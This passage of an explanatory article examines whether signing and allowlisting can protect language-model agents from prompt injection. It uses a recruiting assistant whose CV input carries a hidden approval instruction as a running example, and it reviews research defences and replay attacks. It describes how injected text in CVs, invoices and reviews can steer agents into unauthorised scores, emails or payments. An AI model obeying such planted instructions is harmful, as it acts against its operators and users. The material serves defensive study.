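# Can signing and allowlisting protect language models against malicious instructions?

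## How malicious instructions reach a language model, and how software uses signing and allowlists

A large language model is a program that writes a reply by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text to the passage it was given, until the reply is complete. Companies build applications on these models by sending them instructions in ordinary language along with the text the task requires, such as an email or a web page. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not authorise, by placing them in text it reads.

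Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software weaknesses, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is difficult to check because attacks that defenders stopped and attacks that nobody tried are both missing from the record.

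Malicious programs pose a related problem for ordinary software, and computer security has long used signing and allowlisting to defend against them. Signing lets a computer check who issued a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Allowlisting lets a computer run only programs that somebody has approved. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tried to apply both methods to the text that language models read. Whether this can work depends partly on how the methods operate and partly on what happens to text on its way into a model.

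### How an application builds a prompt

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a firm's recruiting assistant in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer has written a standing instruction to score whether each CV meets the firm's requirements. When a recruiter asks the assistant to compare this week's applicants, the application fetches their CVs and adds the text to the prompt. One applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the assistant to approve the applicant for interview. A person reading the page can't see the sentence, but the software that extracts the text includes it along with the employment history.

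At first the application keeps these parts as separate messages in a list, each labeled by role. The developer's standing instruction is labeled "system", the recruiter's request is labeled "user", and the model's earlier replies are labeled "assistant". Agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, also have a "tool" role for material that comes back from outside. The CV would normally arrive under that label.

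The model, however, processes one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments and symbols. Software called a chat template therefore joins the messages end to end and inserts short markers to show where each one starts or stops. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a library that runs language models, describes the resulting chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The markers have no fixed meaning. Hugging Face gives the example of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. One uses a pair of markers around each user message, while the other puts a speaker label before every turn. A model that receives the wrong markers performs drastically worse. For many models, the template also has to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A marker is more text in the sequence, and it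 has an effect because the model learned in training to continue such text in a particular way.

Developers also want the roles to carry authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should use tool content but never obey it. The applicant's CV belongs at the bottom of that order. But the model follows the order only as well as training taught it to, and no separate mechanism stops the hidden sentence from affecting the score in the way the developer's instruction does. The application cannot remove the CV's influence entirely, because the assistant would then be unable to assess it.

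### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The hidden sentence in the CV is an indirect prompt injection. The applicant has no access to the assistant but can still inject instructions by writing something that the assistant will later process. A direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, as it would if the firm let applicants chat with the assistant through its website and one of them typed an instruction to record a passing score.

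Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, consider indirect injection the harder case for agents with tools. Such an agent reads a lot of text that neither its operator nor its user controls, and an attack can make it take a harmful action, such as leaking a record or transferring money. If the recruiting assistant only displays a score, the recruiter can open the CV and disagree. But if it can also send interview invitations, the applicant's sentence in the CV may cause it to send one in the firm's name before anyone has looked.

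Jailbreaking means getting a model past the safety rules that its maker built into it. A recruiter can jailbreak the assistant without any outside text, by coaxing it into writing something its maker forbids. Willison (2024), who had named prompt injection two years earlier, complained that people kept using that term when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

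Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out, however, that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some attacks also fit both categories. For example, Ye and colleagues count a user message that imitates a system prompt to get round a policy as both. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection still matters for signing and allowlisting, because these methods check where something came from and who approved it. A typical jailbreak comes from the authorised user, so a check on its origin would find nothing wrong.

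### What a digital signature proves

Signing a program begins with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value called a digest. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest. The signer also has a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key stays secret, and anybody may have the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how the pieces combine. Write *m* for the file and *H* for the hash function. The signer computes a signature

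*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends *s* along with *m*. The recipient's computer calculates the digest again from the file it received and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*),

which gives a yes or a no. If somebody altered the file on the way, the digest no longer matches and the answer is no. Anyone can run the check, but only a holder of the private key can make a signature that passes it.

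The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is, because an impostor could generate a pair of keys and publish the public one under a well-known company's name. To address this, a certification authority confirms the signer's identity, then issues and signs a certificate that ties the identity to the public key. The recipient's computer must in turn have a reason to accept the authority's signature. This chain ends in a small set of "trust anchors" that the computer already stores, usually the public keys of top-level authorities. According to CASC's *Code Signing* (2016), an industry white paper, widely distributed software such as Windows and Java includes trusted root certificates for this purpose.

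Certificates expire, and sometimes an authority has to revoke, or withdraw, one early, for instance after someone steals the private key. Revocation protects only computers that check for it or receive an updated set of trust anchors. Because a publisher may have signed many programs under one certificate, the certification authority HARICA warns that revoking it over one flawed program can also affect good programs released later. To limit the damage, an independent time-stamping service adds its own signature and the time of signing, so that a computer can keep accepting code signed before the theft while rejecting code signed after it.

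A valid signature proves that the file is bit for bit the one that was signed, and that the signer had use of a particular private key. The certificate names the key's owner. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) write in *Security Considerations for Code Signing* that the signature identifies who was in control of the code at the time of signing. That person may not have written the code. The identification is reliable only if the private key stays secret, and thieves do sometimes obtain private keys.

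The signature does not show what the code does, and a signer can sign malware. Cooper and colleagues note that the maker of the operating system does not vet ordinary application software, so an administrator or user may have to decide whether to trust its developer. An app store, by contrast, reviews a program against its policy and then signs it with a key the store controls, and a phone may block any program without that signature. The cryptography is the same in both cases, so the extra assurance comes from the store's review and depends on how thorough that review was.

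A valid signature also doesn't show that a program is current. An old version with a known flaw keeps its signature, so Cooper and colleagues recommend signing the version number together with the code where it matters to prevent a return to older versions.

If the applicant signed the CV, the firm could verify that it came from that applicant and that nobody had changed it since, but the hidden sentence would be part of the signed text.

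### How an allowlist decides what may run

Antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as malicious and lets everything else run. An allowlist names the programs that may run, and the computer blocks all others, including malicious programs that nobody has seen before. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which uses the older name for allowlisting, describes this as the method's main advantage over antivirus tools, which do badly against malware that attackers have customised for one target.

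The list needs some way of recognising a program. File names and file sizes are poor identifiers on their own, since an attacker can copy both. Three others do more of the work:

| The list identifies programs by | What may run | Main weakness | When the list needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Everything in a named folder | A malicious file in the folder also runs, unless strict controls limit who can write there | Seldom, since patches usually leave the location unchanged |
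| Publisher | Everything that a named publisher signed | Takes in all of the publisher's programs, including old versions with known flaws | When a publisher is new or changes its signing key |
| File hash | Only files whose exact digest is on the list | Old versions with known flaws keep running until somebody removes their hashes | At every patch, since any change to the file changes its hash |

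More exact identifiers make an allowlist more work to maintain. Sedgewick and colleagues find that combining publisher signatures with hashes generally gives the most accurate control, but warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden. When a patch arrives, the organisation should check its signature to confirm that it is legitimate, then add its hash to the list. If that takes too long, the computer blocks the patched program as unknown. Many products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, whose files go onto the list automatically. This saves a good deal of work, but it approves files that no one has looked at individually.

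Most allowlisting products can also run in an audit mode, which records unlisted programs without stopping them. Organisations use it to find out what a new list would break. When the list is enforced, a strict setting blocks every unlisted program, while a looser one asks the user to accept or reject each unknown program, which leaves the decision to the person an attacker is trying to fool.

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend the method most strongly for high-risk computers where security matters more than unrestricted use, and consider it more practical on centrally managed machines whose workload stays much the same. One of their examples is a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. They think it is generally not feasible for home and small-office machines that aren't centrally managed.

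Signing and allowlisting are often used together. The signature provides evidence of where a program came from, and the allowlist records a decision about whether to run it. Sedgewick and colleagues also mention cross-signing, in which the vendor signs a program to show that it is authentic and the organisation signs it to show local approval.

### The line between programs and data

Both methods rely on the computer being able to distinguish a program from the data it processes. The allowlist on the recruiter's laptop includes a document viewer but no CVs. It would be useless if it had to list them, since new ones arrive from strangers every day. Leaving them off is safe as long as a CV is only data, because the viewer just displays whatever words it contains. The security staff can then check only the fairly small number of files that can run.

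Attackers have repeatedly broken the separation between instructions and data, and Narisetty and colleagues describe prompt injection as the latest in a series of such failures. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has room for, and the excess overwrites the part of memory that controls what the program does next. In cross-site scripting, text that a visitor submits to a website runs as code in other visitors' browsers. Engineers contained these attacks mainly by restoring the separation, for example by making data areas of memory non-executable, and less by getting better at spotting malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues also credit structural changes rather than detection, and they list the fix for prompt injection as "open".

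The closest comparison is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the recruiting firm's website lets applicants look up their application by surname, and a careless developer builds the query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

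The remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = ?`

The database first analyses this text and fixes its structure, which is to look up one column and compare another with a single value. It puts the visitor's input in the gap only after that, so the input cannot become part of the command. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for an applicant with that text as a surname and finds none.

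A developer can write a prompt that looks much the same, with an instruction to score the following CV and then a gap for the CV. But the gap exists only in the application's code. The application fills it before the model starts work, so the model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens. Narisetty and colleagues observe that SQL's grammar lets a parser distinguish code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and training leads models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection.

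Developers can still put tags around the CV, or tell the model that what follows is data. David C accepts that such measures make injection harder. They make one continuation more likely than another, but they don't rule out injection as a parameterised query does.

The comparison with SQL tends to hide the fact that an assistant often needs to act on the contents of a document, whereas a database never needs to act on the contents of a surname. An applicant may ask the firm in a covering letter to reply by email and not to telephone, and a good assistant would take notice. Even with a clean boundary between the developer's words and the applicant's, somebody would still have to decide which of the applicant's requests the assistant should honour.

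### Why interpreters are hard to allowlist

Allowlisting had a version of this problem long before language models. An interpreter, such as Python or the shell that runs typed commands on a Linux computer, is a program that reads a text file of commands, called a script, and carries them out. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Closing the script execution control gap* (2024), the summary of a talk to Linux developers, illustrates the problem with two ways of starting the same script. If a user runs `./script.sh`, the operating system treats the script as a program and can refuse to run it. If the user runs `sh script.sh`, the operating system starts the shell, which is on the allowlist, and the shell then opens the script as a file. The same commands run, but the operating system has approved only the shell.

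Approving an interpreter can thus mean approving every script anyone gives it. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business*, the documentation for the company's allowlisting tool, says this explicitly about interpreters that do not consult the tool, such as many third-party Java and Python engines.

One remedy is for the interpreter to call a function, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, before it runs a script. The function reports whether the kernel, the core of the operating system, would have allowed that file to run as a program, and the interpreter is supposed to act on the result. The documentation calls commands that a user types in directly "much more difficult to check", because there is no file that anyone could have approved beforehand. The available setting blocks all such commands.

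Windows also relies on interpreters to cooperate, and they do so to different degrees. PowerShell, Microsoft's main scripting tool, still runs an unapproved script but restricts the language features it can use. Some other Windows interpreters block such scripts completely. The allowlisting tool doesn't directly control the old command prompt, but it does check any program that a batch file tries to start. Microsoft cautions that its log may record a script as "blocked" when the interpreter has let some of it run.

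Another remedy is to leave the text unchecked but limit its effects. Browsers, for example, run JavaScript from any website without approval. According to the Linux documentation, this is acceptable because the browser should already confine the script to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't harm the rest of the computer.

A language model resembles an interpreter in the respect that matters most for an allowlist, because its behavior depends on text that the approval never covered. The firm can verify the signature on its recruiting application and compare the hash of the model file with an approved value. These checks can both succeed on the day the assistant obeys the hidden sentence, because the approved software has not changed.

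Language models resemble interpreters less closely when it comes to remedies. Python can read a thousand CVs without executing any of their text, because it distinguishes the script it is running from the files the script opens. The cooperative check depends on this distinction, since the interpreter has to identify which file to submit. A language model has no separate place for commands, so any text in the prompt may act as one. A model is also less predictable. An interpreter executes a valid command every time, while a model may ignore the applicant's sentence in one CV and follow a slightly different wording in the next.

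Some of the text in a prompt is like a script. The developer's standing instruction and the firm's scoring guide stay the same from day to day, so somebody can review them, sign them and put their hashes on a list. The CVs are more like commands typed at a keyboard, because they are new each time and nobody can approve their exact words in advance. The setting that bars typed commands has no useful equivalent here, because a recruiting assistant has to read CVs it has not seen before.

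Confinement is easier to apply to language models because it does not require anyone to separate instructions from data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and limiting what the model may do and what its output can reach. The recruiting firm could, for example, let its assistant enter scores but not send email. The hidden sentence might still win the applicant an undeserved score, but a recruiter would have a chance to question it before any invitation went out.

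## The case for signing prompts

The recruiting assistant's standing instruction may pass through several systems before a model reads it. One team writes it and stores it in a repository, software combines it with the rest of the prompt, and another system loads it when the agent starts. Encryption Consulting, which sells code-signing software, points out that somebody could alter the instruction at any of these steps, and that most deployments have no check to detect the change.

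Advocates of prompt signing want to close this gap the way software publishers did. They argue that a prompt that can make an agent transfer money or change a database is in effect a program, even if it is written in English. The agent's software should therefore check who issued the prompt, whether anyone has changed it and whether it is still current. With a signature and a trusted timestamp, the software can check all three by calculation. A filter that looks for suspicious wording can only estimate whether a prompt is malicious, and attackers can keep rewording their prompts to evade it.

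*How to Prevent Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI Systems*, by Keyfactor, another company that sells signing software, also argues that signing is better than keeping an allowlist of approved prompts. A firm with an allowlist would have to add an entry for every new task, even one an agent will perform only once, and the agent would refuse legitimate work until the entry was added. With signing, an authorised person can sign a new instruction as soon as it is written. An allowlist also shows only that an instruction matches an approved one, not who sent it.

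The case for signing is stronger when agents pass work to each other. Keyfactor compares this to a game of telephone, because the second agent can no longer tell the firm's instructions from a stranger's text. A signature stays with the instruction, and each agent can check it again using only the public key. If something goes wrong, the firm has a log that proves who gave each instruction.

All of this concerns instructions that a known person wrote in advance. Since 2024, several designs have also tried to use signatures, or something like them, to protect a model from the other text in its prompt.

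### Secret words and secret tags

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses the word "signature" loosely. The design protects particular commands, such as deleting a file. Before the user's request reaches the model, an encoder replaces "delete", or any phrase that means it, with a nonsense word. Suo adjusted the model so that the nonsense word produces the real deletion command, while ordinary words for deletion produce a dummy command that the surrounding software treats as an error. Emails and web pages do not go through the encoder, so a deletion request hidden in one should produce only the dummy command.

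Suo built the encoder from GPT-4 and tested it on requests in several languages, on synonyms, and on hints that the user wanted a file deleted. It made the right replacement for 96.67% of the hints and for all the other requests. Suo then gave encoded requests from users and plain ones from attackers to two models, a prompted GPT-4 and a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, which is a small model. Neither issued the real command for an attacker. GPT-4 carried out all the users' requests, and ChatGLM-6B carried out between 73% and 100% of them, depending on the type of request.

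The nonsense word works as a password. It stays the same from one request to the next and is not computed from the rest of the sentence, so anyone who learns it can use it to delete a different file. Suo acknowledges that the method depends on keeping the word secret. The test covered a single command, and the attackers neither knew the word nor tried to discover it.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed password with tags that change at every query. The application creates five tags using a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC), a function that mixes a secret key into a hash so that nobody without the key can predict the result. Two tags mark the user's instruction and the outside text. In the model's output, the other three mark its reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anything else.

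Many earlier defences told the model to ignore instructions in outside text, and attackers responded with text telling it to ignore the defence. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model to answer every instruction it finds and put each answer under the right tag. Ordinary software then extracts the answer to the user's instruction and discards the rest. The model might still answer the applicant's hidden sentence, but the recruiter would never see that answer.

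With GPT-3.5, FATH kept the success rate of every attack to 2% or less, and adaptive attacks, which the researchers designed with knowledge of the defence, never succeeded. FATH was much less effective with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, where adaptive attacks succeeded 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal, compared with 60% to 98% without a defence. A far simpler defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the outside text, kept the success rate of these attacks between 33% and 39%. In a separate test of agents with tools, FATH stopped every attack on both models. FATH also made answers somewhat worse. With GPT-3.5 as judge, their average rating out of ten fell from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3 and from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5.

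The researchers then removed parts of FATH to test how much each one mattered. On GPT-3.5, adaptive attacks succeeded in 6% to 18% of attempts without the secret tags, and in 34% to 56% without the instructions on sorting the answers. Both parts helped, the instructions more than the tags. The final filter works only if the model sorts its answers correctly. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) cite their own attacks on FATH in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* when arguing that a model's verdict remains probabilistic.

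### How Prompt Fencing works

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures, and one of the examples is a CV with hidden instructions. The application divides the prompt into segments and puts a "fence" around each. A fence consists of the content *C*, some metadata *M* and a signature

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*C* ‖ *M*)),

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The metadata must include a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted). It may also give a source and a time.

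In the recruiting assistant, the developer's scoring instruction would have the type "instructions" and the rating "trusted", and the CV the type "content" and the rating "untrusted". The application would sign both fences. Its signature on the CV would attach the label "untrusted" to those exact words, so that any later change to the label or the words will show, but it would not vouch for the applicant.

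A security gateway checks the prompt before the model receives it. For each fence, it extracts the content and metadata, puts the metadata in a standard order and verifies the signature. If any fence fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. An applicant can type a false end-of-fence marker into a CV, followed by a fake trusted fence, but cannot produce a valid signature for it.

The gateway checks the signatures but does not look for instructions in the CV. Once the signatures pass, the model receives the fences as more text in the same sequence of tokens, and it must treat the untrusted parts as data. Peh defends this division of labor by arguing that a model works by probabilities and should never be responsible for a cryptographic check, but is good at interpreting language. Current models have not been trained on fences, so the application adds instructions that explain them. Peh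 expects future models to learn to respect fences in training.

If a company trained a model to obey only text labeled "trusted", attackers would write that label into web pages and CVs. The training would then give little protection unless something outside the model could tell real labels from false ones, and that is a good reason to want signatures.

### What stopped the attacks in the Prompt Fencing test

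Peh tested the design by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score restaurant reviews, half of which contained an added instruction to return an impossibly high score. Each model scored the same 100 reviews three times without fences and three times with them, for a total of 300 injection attempts in each condition. The attempts succeeded 260 times without fences (141 of 150 on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini) and never with them. Creating and checking the fences took 2.24 milliseconds per request, a negligible part of the roughly five seconds each request took.

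The signatures probably did not cause this fall. The application had signed each review, including the injected instruction, as untrusted content. The signatures were therefore valid, and the gateway let all 300 injected instructions through to the models.

The fenced prompts also began with rules that the unfenced prompts lacked. Under these rules, the model had to identify every fence and its rating before answering, never treat untrusted content as instructions, and ignore any commands in it. Peh did not test the same fences without signatures, or similar rules without fences, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the signatures, fences and rules. When Wang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for FATH, the instructions mattered more than the secret tags. They used a much older model, but their result makes the rules the more likely explanation here too.

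The 300 attempts also came from only 50 reviews, each repeated three times on each of two models, and all were direct injections that pretended the review had ended. None was designed to get around the rules, so the test does not show how well models obey trust labels under adaptive attack. Peh calls the results a proof of concept and cautions against treating them as a guarantee.

The signature did decide the outcome in one other case. Peh placed a forged trusted fence inside a review, and the gateway rejected the prompt before it reached a model because the signature was invalid. One case is reasonable evidence here because the check gives the same answer every time if the software is correct. But the fence specification also requires the application to escape special characters in the content (replace them with codes). Escaping alone would stop the gateway from mistaking a forged marker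 for a real one, although the prototype did not enforce it.

Rejecting the whole prompt also has a drawback. If the recruiting assistant compares forty CVs in one prompt, one applicant with a forged fence can stop the comparison for everyone. Peh excludes attacks that only stop a system from working.

Signatures add little when a single application collects the text, labels it and sends it directly to the model, because the application already tracks which words came from the developer. They are more useful when labeled text passes through a document store, another department's software or a second agent, any of which could change a label by mistake or after a break-in.

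### Hashes for auditing and signatures on outside text

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) makes authentication one part of a larger framework. Its contributors, who include staff of Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase, hope the framework will become an industry standard that does for agents what HTTPS does for web traffic. It wraps user requests and tool results in tags, and can add to each tag a short hash of details such as the text and its origin. Software can then reject a prompt whose hash no longer matches. The framework also puts security instructions and the firm's policies into the prompt, and enforces limits on the agent's tools from outside the model.

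One of their examples is an invoice with a hidden instruction that replaces the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Here the hashes only provide a record for later investigation, which is a realistic role because the instruction was already in the invoice when the software computed them. The framework relies on its other parts to prevent the payment, including a rule that a person must confirm bank details. Neelou and colleagues report no experiments, so it is not yet possible to judge how well the parts work together.

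*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) adapts code signing more directly. The system packages a text with metadata and a signature. Before the text enters the prompt, a checkpoint checks the signature against a stored set of trusted public keys, and it can also apply access policies. A firm could use this to accept a supplier's signed product manuals and reject altered copies. It would help less with CVs, because the firm has no reason to hold an unknown applicant's public key, or to trust the applicant's instructions even if it had the key.

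### Permissions that can only shrink

Many of the instructions in an agent's work come from the agent itself. When a recruiter asks for a comparison of this week's applicants, the assistant may break the job into smaller tasks and write a prompt for each. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to these derived prompts. They write an authenticated prompt as

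*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*),

where the signature *σ* covers the other fields. Each derived prompt carries the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the root, which is the recruiter's original request. Software can then check where a task came from and compare it with what the recruiter asked for.

The policy field limits what the task may do. It contains a set of allowed resources *A*, a set of denied resources *D* and constraints such as a rate limit. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with the policies of the tool and the organisation:

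*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

A resource stays allowed only if all three policies allow it, and becomes denied if any one of them denies it. The system also keeps the strictest of the constraints. If the recruiting assistant derived a task that used a document tool, the result might be as follows:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Limit |
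|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's request (parent) | CVs, scoring guide, score sheet | Salary records | 200 files an hour |
| Document tool | CVs, score sheet, salary records | Nothing | 50 files an hour |
| Firm | CVs, scoring guide, score sheet, email | Medical notes | 100 files an hour |
| Derived task (child) | CVs, score sheet | Salary records, medical notes | 50 files an hour |

If the hidden sentence in a CV now leads the assistant to try to send an email, an enforcement point outside the model blocks the call, because email is not on the derived task's allowlist. The sentence could still lead the assistant to enter an undeserved score, because the score sheet is on the list.

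Rajagopalan and Rao prove that no chain of derived prompts can regain a permission that an earlier prompt lacked, because an intersection excludes anything missing from one of the original sets and a union keeps every denied item. This holds however the model behaves, as long as the system computes the combination at each step.

The published procedure does not compare a call's policy with its parent's, although the paper describes checking the parent's signature elsewhere. The enforcement point checks the signature on the current call and combines that call's policy with the tool's and the organisation's. If a programmer followed the procedure literally, a compromised agent might be able to attach a broader policy than its parent had. The tool's and the organisation's limits would still apply.

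The design also protects the agent's history, which the authors call its context. After each tool call the system computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ signature on the call ‖ result),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function. Each value depends on the one before it, so anyone who inserts a false entry, such as a claim that the user is an administrator, breaks the chain from that point on. Only the user or agent that owns the context may update it. The context can also hold signed proof that an earlier step is complete. The recruiting firm could use this to prevent scoring until software has removed the applicants' names.

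The record contains everything the document tool returns, including any sentence hidden in a CV, so the chain does not keep hostile text out of the record.

Rajagopalan and Rao claim that their system detected 100% of attacks across six categories, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They do not report how many attacks they ran, which models they used or what legitimate work they tested. They promise the full evaluation in appendices once their paper is accepted. The published evidence consists mainly of four worked scenarios. In one, the agent reads a document containing an instruction to search for a credentials file, and the system's first layer blocks the request because credentials are already on the denied list. This scenario shows how the policy should work, but the block depends on someone having foreseen the danger.

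The authors also call the six categories exhaustive without showing that they are. In one category, an attacker rephrases a forbidden request so that it looks harmless. The defence against this uses a model to score how far a task has drifted from the user's request, and the authors classify that layer as advisory. With so little detail, the 100% figure is weak evidence. They do acknowledge a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, in that their system enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

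### When the agent signs its own instructions

In this design, the agent signs derived prompts with its own key. Suppose the assistant reads the CV with the hidden sentence and then writes itself a task to record the applicant as approved. Its software adds the recruiter's original request to the package and signs the package, and every signature verifies. The signatures show that this agent issued the task while working on the recruiter's request, and that nobody has altered it since. They cannot show whether the idea came from the recruiter or the applicant, because the model had combined their words before the software signed the task.

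Rajagopalan and Rao list signature verification as their defence against injection. It should stop an attacker from submitting a separate prompt, because that prompt would have no valid signature. It doesn't stop hostile text that changes what the agent writes, and only the policy limits the damage then. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their signatures and hash chains do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

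A test of a different system showed the same limit. For *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built a monitor outside the model. It admits only authenticated records and allows file deletion only within the scope of a token, a checkable grant of permission. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside a token's scope was lost. But in 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with a valid token caused deletions within that token's scope. Leong treats the 750 rejections as a test that the checks work correctly, not as an estimate of how well the monitor would resist adaptive attackers.

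One way to avoid the problem is for a person to sign the plan before the agent reads anything hostile. In the system that Weng and colleagues propose, a member of staff signs the head of a list of instructions, and each instruction contains the hash of the next, so nobody can replace or reorder them. Software outside the model releases one instruction at a time and allows a tool call only if its details fit that instruction. The system does not try to prevent the model itself from being hijacked. In their tests, which included AgentDojo, a widely used test that mixes office tasks with injected instructions, the attack success rate fell to near zero. The system is less flexible, however, because Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their tools freely as they work, which is much of what people want agents for.

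*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, also has a person sign the plan, but in a structured format instead of ordinary language. The same mission must always produce the same bytes, and two different missions must never be accepted as the same one. The structured version controls what the robot does, and the system keeps the operator's original sentence only as an explanation for people. This leaves the model less room to interpret the signed instruction in a way the signer did not expect.

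### Replaying a genuine instruction

An attacker may not need to forge or alter anything if they can capture a signed instruction and submit it again, which is called a replay attack. Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* gives the example of a signed instruction to transfer 1,728 dollars to a particular account. If an attacker resubmits it with its signature a week later, the signature is still valid and the agent may pay twice.

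The usual defence is a freshness check. The signing service includes a trusted timestamp, and the verifier rejects any instruction older than a set limit. Keyfactor suggests a limit of seconds to minutes for a live session and minutes to hours for scheduled work. A copy submitted within the limit will still pass.

Rajagopalan and Rao close this gap with sequence numbers. Each tool call includes the current sequence number for the agent's context, which increases after the call, so a repeated call has the wrong number. They also check timestamps. Sequence numbers need more coordination than timestamps because the verifier needs to know the current number in addition to having a clock and a public key.

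Prompt Fencing makes the timestamp optional, and Peh's published verification steps do not check its age. Someone with access to the system between the signing and the gateway could therefore replace the current scoring instruction with an older signed one that the developer has since corrected. A short time limit would be a poor remedy because the assistant is supposed to use the same instruction for months. Signing the version number, as Cooper and colleagues recommend for software, would help here too, as long as the gateway knows which version is current.

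### What vendors promise

Companies that sell signing products disagree about what signing does against prompt injection, and so do Keyfactor's own publications. In Security Point Break's *You Wouldn’t Run Unsigned Code* (2026), Keyfactor executive Ellen Boehm Alkiewicz writes that signing prompts provides "deterministic protection against prompt injection, tampering and replay attacks". She adds that it ensures agents act only on instructions from authorised systems or people.

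Keyfactor is more cautious in its explanation of prompt signing. It says that a signature does not prove an instruction is safe and does not cover what an agent reads after launch, such as retrieved documents or tool results. It recommends signing an input only if it is written in a separate step before the agent acts on it, the issuer is identifiable and authorised, and an unauthorised version would pose a real risk. System prompts, task specifications and approvals qualify, but users' chat messages, tool results and the model's own output do not. Tasks that one agent hands to another also qualify, though they can raise the same difficulty as derived prompts if the first agent has read hostile text.

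Encryption Consulting is the most explicit about which attacks signing helps against. It answers "yes" for tampering with a system prompt and for unauthorised instructions sent from a compromised system, "partly" for replay, and "no" for direct injection through user input and indirect injection through retrieved content.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prompt injection. Signing gives deterministic protection against someone who changes or replaces the signed instruction. Keyfactor's guide to preventing injection refers to this kind of attack when it includes an injection payload among the changes that would invalidate a signature. But an indirect injection usually leaves the signed instruction unchanged. The recruiting assistant receives the scoring instruction exactly as the developer signed it, and the hidden sentence arrives separately in the CV. Alkiewicz's claim is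 too broad because it doesn't hold for indirect injection, which is the more common worry for agents that read outside text.

The companies that make narrower claims still describe something useful. A firm with many teams and agents has good reason to check that nobody has altered its standing instructions, and it may be able to reuse the keys, certificates and approval procedures it already has for software. But Encryption Consulting reports that prompt signing had no dedicated standard as of mid-2026, and it advises early adopters to document exactly what they sign and verify.

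## The case for signing tools and skills

An agent also loads some text that stays the same from one task to the next. If the recruiting firm connects its assistant to the interviewers' calendars, the assistant receives the same description of the calendar tool every time. It may also load a skill, which is a package of natural-language instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as arranging an interview. The firm can review a tool description or a skill in advance, which it can't do with a conversation. Some researchers and companies therefore propose signing these fixed components, so that the agent's software can refuse any unapproved version.

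*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design in which reviewing a skill once in advance can spare a firm many later interruptions. The design treats every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it. While an agent uses an unverified skill, a person must approve each irreversible action. With a verified skill, the agent needs approval only for actions that go beyond the skill's manifest, a file that declares what the skill contains and may do.

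### How a tool describes itself to a model

Agents commonly find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Arcade, a company that runs MCP gateways for businesses, nearly all agent software now supports it.

A program called a server offers the tools. The agent's software requests a list of them, and the server returns a name, a description and a schema for each tool. The schema formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The software passes all this to the model, which picks a tool and writes the inputs. The software then sends the call to the server and adds the result to the prompt.

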